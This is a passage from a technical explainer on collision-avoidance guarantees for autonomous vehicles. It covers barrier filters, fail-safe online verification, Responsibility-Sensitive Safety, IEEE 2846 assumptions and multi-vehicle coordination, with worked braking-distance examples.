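A formula for $h$ is not always this easy to find, but the simpler choice of using the distance itself can allow a crash. With $h=d$, the same condition lets the distance shrink by at most $d$ metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the filter does not make the car brake until the wall is 15 metres away. The car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.7 metres per second.

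*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* points out that many existing barrier filters apply their safety condition only to the next step. By the time that condition requires braking, the car may be unable to brake hard enough. The optimisation problem then has no solution, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

The paper addresses this by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked fully along its route until it stopped, and using the smallest margin along the way as the barrier. In the wall example, the barrier is again the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. In the paper's model, vehicles in a safe state can always make this full stop, so the filter always has at least one solution.

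The paper compared this filter with others in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and intersection in Aachen, Germany. It used ten policies from an early stage of training, which drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
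|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – |
| Five barrier filters with a one-step condition | 0.25 to 1.22 | – |
| Shield that replaces any unsafe action with full braking | 0 | 65.7 |
| Barrier that includes braking to a standstill | 0 | 3.3 |

Looking ahead mattered more than exact geometry. A filter that used rougher vehicle shapes but looked ahead to a standstill had no collisions, while a one-step filter with the exact shapes still had 0.61 per kilometre. When vehicles used a one-step filter, every collision followed a step at which the optimisation had no solution. The collision counts include contact with lane edges, and a crash between two vehicles counts twice.

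These runs total only 14 vehicle-hours, which is very weak evidence about rare crashes. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers every trip that meets its assumptions. The simulation checks that the software implements the proof correctly and that vehicles still reach their destinations. About 1.2 vehicles a second arrived with the filter, compared with 0.87 without it.

Policies still needed a filter after full training. With a common safety reward, fully trained policies running without the filter had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map where they trained and 1.27 on the other. A reward based on the braking barrier reduced these figures to 0.05 and 0.59. In a separate test, the early policies trained further with the filter on and a penalty for each correction. They had no collisions during this training, and afterwards their collision rate without the filter was 0.04 per kilometre,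 down from 0.89.

The filter does not ensure that the driving is lawful. In another test, filtered policies replaced 1,264 human drivers whom a drone had recorded on the roundabout. They covered the same 115 kilometres without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly by entering smaller gaps. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. In one case, the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. Entering ahead of it was probably a violation under the Vienna Convention's definition of giving way, but the filter had no rule about right of way.

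### Online verification with a fail-safe manoeuvre

Online verification checks each plan while the car is driving, so it doesn't need a formula or a grid for every possible state. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published a well-known version in 2020. Its central rule, according to the Technical University of Munich's *The accident preventers* (2020), is that the car may follow only routes that are free of foreseeable collisions and for which the software has found an emergency manoeuvre.

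Pek and Althoff describe the method in more detail in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Each cycle has five steps.

1. An ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path.
2. The software calculates every position that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path from which the car can still get to safety. This is the time-to-react.
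4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, by braking or swerving, that ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car follows the proposed path and keeps the manoeuvre in reserve. If it fails, the car continues with its last verified plan, including the fail-safe ending.

The safety argument works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every later cycle, it has either a new verified plan or the rest of an old one, and both end safely. A planner that is slow or makes bad proposals can therefore delay the car but not endanger it.

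Suppose the wall is 30 metres ahead and the planner proposes to keep driving at 15 metres per second. With the 0.2-second delay, the car must give the brake command at least 21.75 metres from the wall, a point it reaches after 0.55 seconds. The software can approve a plan to hold a constant speed for 0.55 seconds and then brake fully. If no better plan passes the check in that time, the car brakes.

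When there is room beside an obstacle, a car can often wait longer to swerve than to brake. Pek and Althoff limited their test car to 4 metres per second squared when braking and 8 when accelerating sideways, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for each. By their formulas, a car travelling at 15 metres per second then needs about 33 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle but about 19 metres to move over one lane.

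Researchers carried out 127 test drives with a BMW 7-series. In one scenario, they used a deliberately dangerous planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a foam figure represented a pedestrian walking into the lane, with the walking simulated. The BMW moved into the next lane at about 12 metres per second and then stopped.

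The BMW remained safe in all 127 drives. This is good evidence that a real car can carry out the planned manoeuvres, even though the planner uses a simplified model of how a car moves. But the team designed the situations and simulated the moving road users, so the results are little evidence of how often the method would fail in ordinary traffic.

To find out how often the software would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route into Munich and analysed them afterwards. They reported the drive with the most interventions. The software found a fail-safe manoeuvre in 98.36 percent of 6,157 checks and failed to find one in 101. Intervention would have been justified in about 47 of these cases, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead or because the car's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain. The other 54 or so were false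 alarms. Most occurred because the software did not yet include the rules on right of way, and others because the optimiser missed a solution that existed.

The software checks several times a second, so one awkward situation can produce several failed checks, and the 54 false alarms do not amount to 54 unnecessary stops. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 percent. The 2020 team also tested their module in a simulation built from recorded Munich traffic, with the module looking three to six seconds ahead. According to TUM, Althoff said the module prevented accidents without making the driving worse.

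### What the guarantees rest on

All three methods need a correct model of the car. The barrier in the table puts $h$ at 1.25 metres when the wall is 20 metres away, so the filter treats that state as safe. But the car at the start of this section was in that state and hit the wall at 4.6 metres per second, because its brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. If the brakes responded at once but a damp road limited braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car would hit the wall at 5 metres per second.

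A designer can include both effects by subtracting the reaction distance and assuming the weaker braking. At 20 metres, $h$ then becomes $20-3-22.5=-5.5$ metres. This only helps if the designer knows the worst delay and road conditions the vehicle could face. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, also limits the method's guarantee to disturbances within known bounds. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, object that barrier methods depend heavily on accurate models, which are hard to design for complex traffic.

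The car must also detect the wall. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors pick up every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. Small errors in position matter as well. In the Aachen simulations, the filter kept vehicles at least 10 centimetres apart and relied on each one to broadcast its exact position and route. Isele and colleagues, who also worked with a real car, allowed 2 metres for uncertainty in each detected vehicle's position.

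A separate detector can reduce the danger of missed obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a learned driving system with a safety layer that brakes when the learned system fails to detect something in the vehicle's path. The combined system had no collisions in simulated tests with an obstacle in the lane. The approach works only if the two systems don't miss the same object.

The controller checks for safety at intervals. At ten checks a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between checks. The proof in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* covers the moments of the checks but not the motion between them. A designer can account for that motion by calculating how far the vehicles can move in one interval and adding enough clearance to cover it.

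Some methods use probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Isele and colleagues forbid actions that would bring the car too close to the predicted positions of other vehicles, and their policies learned to turn at intersections without collisions. Their guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case one because it assumes that other drivers follow a known distribution and are not hostile. In their worked example, the safety margin is 7.6 standard deviations wide, but their formula guarantees only that a vehicle will leave it less than about 0.9 percent of the time. The true figure is probably far lower, but they can't prove that without stronger assumptions.

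### What they cost in caution and computing time

The methods act at different moments in the wall example. The table assumes that the policy holds 15 metres per second until the filter intervenes and that reaction time is zero.

| Method | First intervention | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability with a switch at $V=0$ | Full braking at 18.75 m | Long calculation in advance; impractical on a grid beyond about five dimensions |
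| Control barrier function | Gentle braking from 33.75 m | About 13 ms per step in the Aachen simulations |
| Online verification | Full braking at 18.75 m | About 36 ms per check in the Munich drives |

The barrier gives a smoother ride but interferes with the policy sooner. A designer can delay this interference by letting $h$ fall faster, but the car then has to brake harder later. Both computing times are short enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

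Simplifying the car's shape also makes the filter more cautious. Xu and colleagues cover the car with circles to make the calculation easier. Three circles that cover a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide stick out by about 26 centimetres on each side, so the filter may stop the car from using a narrow gap it could fit through.

Filters also intervene when no collision would have happened. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulated an intersection without traffic lights, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of them, but it also changed the driving in some cases that would have ended safely. Zero collisions in 100 cases is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent.

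Systems that correct a planner without a guaranteed safe set can trade safety for progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts the path of a learned planner called VAD. On 220 routes, the layer cut collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. On a subset of 36 routes, the full system had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the term that rewards progress, it had 2 collisions and completed 15 routes.

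*Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* found that when many people are nearby, so many states could lead to an inevitable collision that a robot avoiding all of them has to stop and wait too often. The paper's method instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state and lets the robot proceed if that probability is low enough. The estimate also accounts for people moving out of the robot's way.

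## What may a vehicle assume about other road users?

Unlike the wall in the earlier examples, other road users move, so any proof that a vehicle won't collide with them has to assume limits on what they may do.

Suppose a robotaxi and another car approach each other on a two-lane road, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with 2 metres between their paths. If the other driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that car crosses the 2 metres in one second, during which the gap between the cars shrinks by 40 metres. A robotaxi that had to allow for such a swerve would have to treat every oncoming car within 40 metres as a possible crash that it might be unable to prevent. Braking would not help much, because the other driver could still steer into it. If a vehicle must assume that other road users may do anything physically possible, often its only safe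 choice is not to drive.

### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this difficulty for robots in crowds in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although a usable path normally exists. According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), this usually happens because the robot predicts each person's path separately, and each prediction becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. The areas where people might be soon leave no clear path between them.

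Trautman shows that better prediction alone does not solve the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person was heading, it would find no gap when people walked towards it shoulder to shoulder. People make room for someone coming the other way, but a planner that predicts each person separately does not account for this. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

Trautman's planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so it can account for people making room. He tested several planners in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

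Cars can have the same problem in a milder form. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that creeps across an intersection. But Trautman's remedy is hard to apply under a strict safety requirement, because his planner relies on how people usually behave and provides no guarantee when someone behaves differently. A car needs assumptions that other road users almost always satisfy and that still leave it room to drive.

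### The five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the 2017 model by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, is a well-known attempt to write such assumptions down. It starts from the duty of care in the law on liability for harm, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and it lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about everyone else. The three researchers began with five common-sense rules:

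1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when somebody else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction. Under the formal version, a car without priority may also merge onto a main road if the traffic there has room to stop for it. RSS therefore also assumes some cooperation from other road users, but only as much braking as its formulas specify.

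### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

This is the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used for German motorways, except that the rear car may also accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$. The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, $b_r$ is the rear car's weakest braking, and $b_f$ is the front car's hardest. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

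Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds. It covers 10.4 metres in that time and reaches 21.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 metres per second squared, stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 16 metres.

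| Rear car's weakest braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 43.2 |
| 4 | no limit | 68.2 |

The choice of assumptions greatly affects how much traffic a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep exactly the minimum gap, one lane carries about 3,500 cars an hour with the assumptions in the first row but only about 1,500 with those in the third. But the smaller gap is riskier. If a designer assumes that both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at almost 6 metres per second (21 km/h), even if the rear car did not accelerate before braking.

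No one can prove mathematically which row is right. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) suggests that each jurisdiction could adjust the numbers, much as it sets speed limits. One country might require larger gaps, while another might prefer cars that fit more smoothly into its traffic.

### The proper response

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, and cars driving one behind the other are already too close sideways, so the required reaction, which RSS calls the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a rear car has come too close to the one ahead, it must brake at a rate of at least $b_r$ once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If two cars side by side drift too close together,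 both must stop moving sideways.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction, like the argument for fail-safe manoeuvres. A collision cannot happen before the gap becomes unsafe. Just before the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car by definition still has enough room to respond and stop. It therefore gets through the dangerous period without contact, and once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the model avoids collisions in the lengthwise direction.

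A car can apply the rules to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits. This works only if the definitions are chosen carefully. For example, if a front car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors extend the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. They conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users comply with the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019) applies a variant to driver assistance, where automatic braking helps human drivers comply too. Until nearly everyone has such a system, robotaxis will share the road with people who often break the rules.

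Engineers also use the RSS distances without the guarantee. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) turns them into a risk term in the reward for training a driving policy. But the policy can accept more risk to make more progress, so the guarantee no longer applies to it.

### What IEEE 2846 asks a maker to assume

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issued standard 2846, which covers assumptions about other road users. According to IEEE (2022), the standard is still active and has a 2025 amendment. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must take into account, expressed as limits on how other road users move. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) sets out the minimum list for four scenarios based on the standard.

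| Where the other road user is | What the model must put a limit on |
|---|---|
| Ahead in the same lane | Hardest braking |
| Behind in the same lane | Strongest acceleration and weakest braking |
| Alongside | Sideways speed, acceleration and braking; heading; drift within the lane |
| Crossing on foot or by bicycle | Speed and acceleration in both directions; braking; rate of turning; drift |

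Each limit should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase the European Commission does not define. Certad and colleagues use a definition from an industry standard, which requires the behaviour to be technically possible and to occur at a credible or measurable rate. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea by asking whether a driver would really expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment.

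The standard has a narrow scope. IEEE's working group excludes errors in perception and prediction, and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard leaves open how the operational design domain (ODD) should affect the assumptions. The standard also contains no procedure for testing conformity and does not prescribe how the vehicle itself must behave, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out, so two conforming vehicles may still be unsafe together.

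A maker can therefore consider every item on the list and still choose a bad number. Certad and colleagues took their numbers from nearly three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen, which showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They set each limit at the highest or lowest value they observed. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared.

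That would be a dangerous assumption, even though it fairly describes three quiet hours. With $b_f=2$ and $b_r=4$, and the other values as before, the RSS formula gives a safe gap of zero at 72 km/h. Any emergency stop by the car ahead would then cause a crash. The limit for pedestrians beside the road has a similar weakness. They moved sideways at no more than 0.22 metres per second, but the scenario includes only people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's. Somebody who steps off the kerb belongs to a different scenario, and the car must detect in time which scenario applies.

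IEEE published further guidance (IEEE 3321) on finding and checking such values. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also describes using statistics to decide which scenarios are foreseeable in a given ODD. Statistics can show how often drivers brake hard, but somebody still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a vehicle may ignore it.

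### Ice, worn brakes and other uncertain quantities

The zero in the campus example also reveals a flaw in the formula. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. A rear car with better brakes can have a calculated stopping point behind the front car's and still hit the front car before reaching it. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can. Koopman and colleagues add a check for the moment when both cars have the same speed, which gives a minimum gap of about 2.2 metres with the campus numbers. The flaw matters for robotaxis because a designer may well assume they have better brakes than the cars they follow.

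Their wider criticism is that nobody knows the quantities in the formula exactly. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface and the slope, and a car in a tight bend needs part of its grip for turning. Brakes fade when they overheat. The car ahead may have better tyres than its maker fitted, or it may brake on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice half a metre to the side. Sensor readings also contain errors, and a run of bad readings could always cause a crash.

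Assuming the worst value for every quantity is cautious but requires very long gaps between vehicles. In one example, both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the car ahead on a good surface and the one behind on ice, and the safe gap is more than half a kilometre. A robotaxi that kept such a gap on a dry summer day would be useless, and other drivers would keep filling the space.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at nearly constant speed, and another might cover hills with patches of ice. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each micro-ODD from its own worst case, and the car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change. It can also switch early, for example by using the icy setting near a bridge in freezing weather before it detects any ice.

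This is probably the best available reply, but it has a clear drawback. The proof holds only if the car has selected the right micro-ODD, and that selection depends on probabilities. The paper acknowledges that this can look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argues that it is still an improvement because engineers can separate what they have proved from what they have estimated. A fleet operator could also measure how often its cars select the wrong micro-ODD, which would be much harder if the uncertainty were spread through every formula.

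Acceleration and braking limits can also be estimated from traffic while driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, infers these limits from the vehicles' recent paths instead of using fixed thresholds. This makes predictions less conservative, but the method has the same weakness as the campus data. A driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds may still be able to brake at 8 metres per second squared.

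The response time can also change during a trip. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send part of their computing to a server over a wireless link. If this raised the response time from 0.5 to 1 second, the 16-metre gap in the earlier example would double to 32 metres. They add a state called guarded, between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the slower remote computer but long enough for the car to switch back to its own. The car then prepares to switch and does so before the gap becomes too short for its own computer too. They report better safety than existing methods in simulation, and they also ran the system on a real test car.

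### People hidden behind parked cars

RSS also requires a car to allow for a hidden road user behind every obstruction, but the car may assume that this road user moves at a reasonable speed. The regulator or designer has to choose that speed.

Suppose a robotaxi passes a row of parked vans, leaving 1.5 metres between its side and theirs. A hidden pedestrian who steps out at speed $u$ reaches the robotaxi's path after $T=1.5/u$ seconds. To avoid hitting the pedestrian with its front, the car must either stop short of the crossing point or reach that point first. One of these is always possible if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would cover in time $T$ at constant speed:

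$$v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le vT\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\le 2b\,(T-\rho).$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car may drive at up to about 25 km/h if it assumes that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 5 km/h. If they could move at 7 km/h (2 metres per second), the limit falls to 11 km/h. If a child could run out at 11 km/h (3 metres per second), $T$ equals the response time and no speed is low enough.

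The car could keep further away from the vans if the street is wide enough. Otherwise, as Koopman and colleagues observe, treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to run out would bring traffic to a permanent standstill. They would let the car's caution depend on the evidence. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the road should make the car slow down sharply. Careful people drive this way, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a child who runs out in the middle of the night without any such warning.

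### Causing a collision and failing to avoid one

In RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they did not make the proper response. Mobileye believes that a vehicle following the five rules "will never cause an accident". If "cause" means being responsible in the RSS sense, this is true by definition. The substantive claims in RSS are that a car that follows the rules will not hit the car ahead while the stated limits hold, and that nobody will collide if all road users follow the rules.

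The fifth rule requires somewhat more than avoiding blame. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must take evasive action when it can, even if that means crossing a lane marking. But the formal definition covers only manoeuvres that prevent the collision. The car waiting at the red light in the first example could soften the impact by pulling away but could not avoid it, so RSS does not require it to try. The European rule on hidden pedestrians is stricter here because it requires the vehicle to reduce its impact speed when it can't avoid the collision.

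In some collisions, no one is clearly responsible. Suppose a robotaxi follows a car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a broken-down vehicle. RSS lets the robotaxi assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. If the robotaxi has no room to swerve, it hits the broken-down vehicle and injures the people inside, even though it broke no rule. The driver ahead broke a rule by not keeping a safe distance, but is not involved in the crash.

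*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that the model can also assign responsibility to the wrong party when a vehicle helps someone by departing from the proper response. For example, a car might move too close to a vehicle in the next lane to make room for a cyclist who has lost her balance.

A vehicle should do more than avoid blame, although it can't be required to prevent every collision. Defenders of RSS can argue that a vehicle controls only its own conduct, and that a duty to prevent every collision would leave it frozen in place. But if an operator's records show that drivers run a particular stop sign every day, its cars should approach that junction ready to brake, whoever would be at fault. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise rejects the inference that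 vehicles are safe enough because they are usually blameless.

Researchers now test separately whether a vehicle could have avoided a collision. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces the vehicle under test with a reference driver and keeps the other car's path fixed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the vehicle should have avoided it too. The main reference driver is a model of a competent, careful human. RSS is one of two further checks, so a result need not depend on a single idea of good driving. *ScenePilot* (2026) treats the RSS distances as too conservative for finding avoidable crashes and derives a version based on physical limits.

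*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) used a language model to generate simulated traffic scenarios intended to cause collisions. It counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. The avoidable share was 39.8 percent when the simulator's built-in autopilot was driving and 84.1 percent when a learned controller was. This test counts collisions as avoidable too readily, because its stopping distance includes no reaction time. The results show that a car can have room to avoid a crash and fail to use it, but not how often such crashes would happen in real traffic, because the scenarios were designed to cause them.

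Even when a hazard appears suddenly, a car can often avoid it by braking alone. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the path of a car in driving scenes. With half a second of warning, braking at up to 8 metres per second squared would have prevented the collision in 78 percent of cases in one test set and 72 percent in the other. With a longer warning, it would have been enough in every case.

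## What changes when many vehicles are controlled at once?

A robotaxi operator has to make assumptions about human drivers, but it writes the software for every vehicle in its own fleet, so it can make those vehicles share their positions and routes and coordinate which goes first. Even so, keeping many vehicles apart is harder than keeping one vehicle safe, because an action that prevents one collision can cause another.

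A group of $n$ vehicles contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs its own constraint against contact. Twenty vehicles make 190 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, want autonomous vehicles to avoid collisions "under all circumstances" and treat the task as a game in which all vehicles share one reward. With the constraint for each pair written out, the problem is

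$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_{ij}(s_t)\ge 0\ \text{ for every pair } i,j \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of vehicle $i$, $J$ is the expected total of the shared reward, discounted as before, $s_t$ is the joint state of all the vehicles, and $h_{ij}$ is the gap between vehicles $i$ and $j$ minus the clearance they must keep.

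The gap between two vehicles depends on what both do. Holding speed towards a junction is safe only if the car on the side road stops, so a controller can't tell whether the action is safe without knowing what the other car will do. Each vehicle's sensors also cover only part of the scene, so two robotaxis on either side of a parked lorry may not detect each other.

Learning makes this harder because the policies may all change at once. Suppose two simulated cars meet at a merge and both usually give way. Each learns from the last batch of trips that it can safely go first. If both policies change in the same update, the cars collide in the next batch, although each change would have worked if the other car had kept its old policy.

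A single central controller would avoid such misunderstandings, but it would have too many combinations of actions to consider. With 20 vehicles and five possible actions each, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, joint actions at every step. Researchers therefore often use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which they train the policies together using information from all the vehicles, then let each vehicle act on what it observes or receives by radio.

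### Three cars in a line

Checking each pair of vehicles separately is not enough. Suppose three cars, each 5 metres long, are in a single lane with no room to swerve. Car A has broken down. Car B is 20 metres behind it, and car C is 5 metres behind B. B and C are both travelling at 15 metres per second. B can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but C has worn brakes and manages only 4. The example ignores reaction times.

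| Cars considered | Can they avoid contact? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes. B needs 18.75 m to stop and has 20 m. |
| B and C | Yes. B can keep driving while C brakes and drops back. |
| A and C | Yes. C needs 28.1 m to stop and has 30 m. |
| A, B and C | No. B must stop within 20 m, which leaves C at most 25 m. |

B must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared or more to stop before it reaches A, but at 4.9 or less to leave C enough room. It can't do both, so at least one collision is certain even though every pair is safe considered alone.

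*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same effect with simulated air taxis. Two aircraft near the edge of their safe set pass each other without trouble. When a third joins them, each pair is still inside its own safe set, but the aircraft come too close whatever maneuvers they make. Researchers call a region where this happens a leaky corner. Calculating the safe set for all three aircraft together would reveal it, but that calculation involves nine quantities instead of the five for a pair, and five is already about the practical limit for a grid.

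If C belongs to the fleet, the operator can program it to stay at least 9.4 metres behind B, so that C can stop without hitting B even if B brakes fully. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the rear car responsible for keeping this distance, and the middle car then has no conflict to resolve.

If a person drives C, the operator can't command it to drop back, so only B can make room. With 23.1 metres between itself and A, B could brake gently enough for C to stop too. If C's driver takes a second to react, B needs about 39 metres. Careful drivers similarly leave more space ahead when somebody is following too closely.

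### Deadlock and the duty to give way

In a deadlock, every vehicle is safe but none can move, because each is waiting for another. It can happen when four cars arrive together at a crossroads where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. Each car has another on its right, so all four wait.

A safety filter can cause a deadlock too. Suppose two robotaxis face each other at a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for only one. Both policies propose to drive on, and the filter stops both cars. The same thing happens at the next step. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filters minimise the change to the current action without looking further ahead.

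Two robotaxis from one fleet can decide which goes first by an arbitrary rule, such as giving priority to the car with the lower registration number. A human driver doesn't know the rule, so a robotaxi that meets a human driver has to back off or show by its movement what it intends to do.

When both vehicles can still move, the software must decide how much each should give way. In one version of the filter by Choi and colleagues, two cooperating vehicles solve the same optimisation problem to find the pair of safe actions that differs least from their policies' outputs. Each vehicle then carries out its own action.

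*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a paper from November 2026, divides a budget instead. Its braking barrier gives each pair a margin, and the filter lets this margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction at each step. If the margin is 2 metres and the fraction is one half, the two vehicles may use up 1 metre between them. Vehicle $i$ receives the share

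$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how far $j$ lies ahead of $i$ (zero if $j$ is behind) and $\ell$ is a car length of 4.6 metres. If one car is 20 metres behind another, the rear car gets $24.6/29.2$, or 84 percent of the budget, and the front car gets 16 percent. The rear car gets more because it is the one that can close the gap, while the front car would have little use for a larger share. The safety proof holds for any two shares that add up to one, so the formula affects only how freely each car can drive.

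The two cars must also measure their movements in the same way. In an older method, each car gets half of the permitted decrease and checks its own movement against the other's predicted braking. But both cars depart from those predictions at once, and the direction of the shortest gap turns as they steer, so two movements that each pass the check can together exceed the permitted decrease. In 4 of 60 simulated runs, cars using this method reached states from which full braking would no longer have kept the required clearance, although no collision followed. The 2026 paper fixes the direction in advance and measures both movements along it.

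### Limits on expected cost for groups

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), by Shangding Gu and colleagues, extends the average-cost constraint to groups. According to Li and Azizan, each of its training updates should increase the reward while keeping the expected cost of a trip below a threshold. If each of 20 vehicles is allowed an average of 0.001 collisions per run, the group can average ten crashes in 1,000 runs, since a crash between two vehicles counts against both.

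Li and Azizan also object that MACPO and similar methods generally assume that the vehicles start from a state in which they can stay safe. Their method gives each vehicle two policies. One learns how to stay safe for as long as possible, which shows where the safe set ends. The other maximises the reward inside that set and reduces violations outside it. The vehicles update their policies one at a time, so each responds to the others' latest policies. This prevents the mistake at the merge, where both cars decided to go first.

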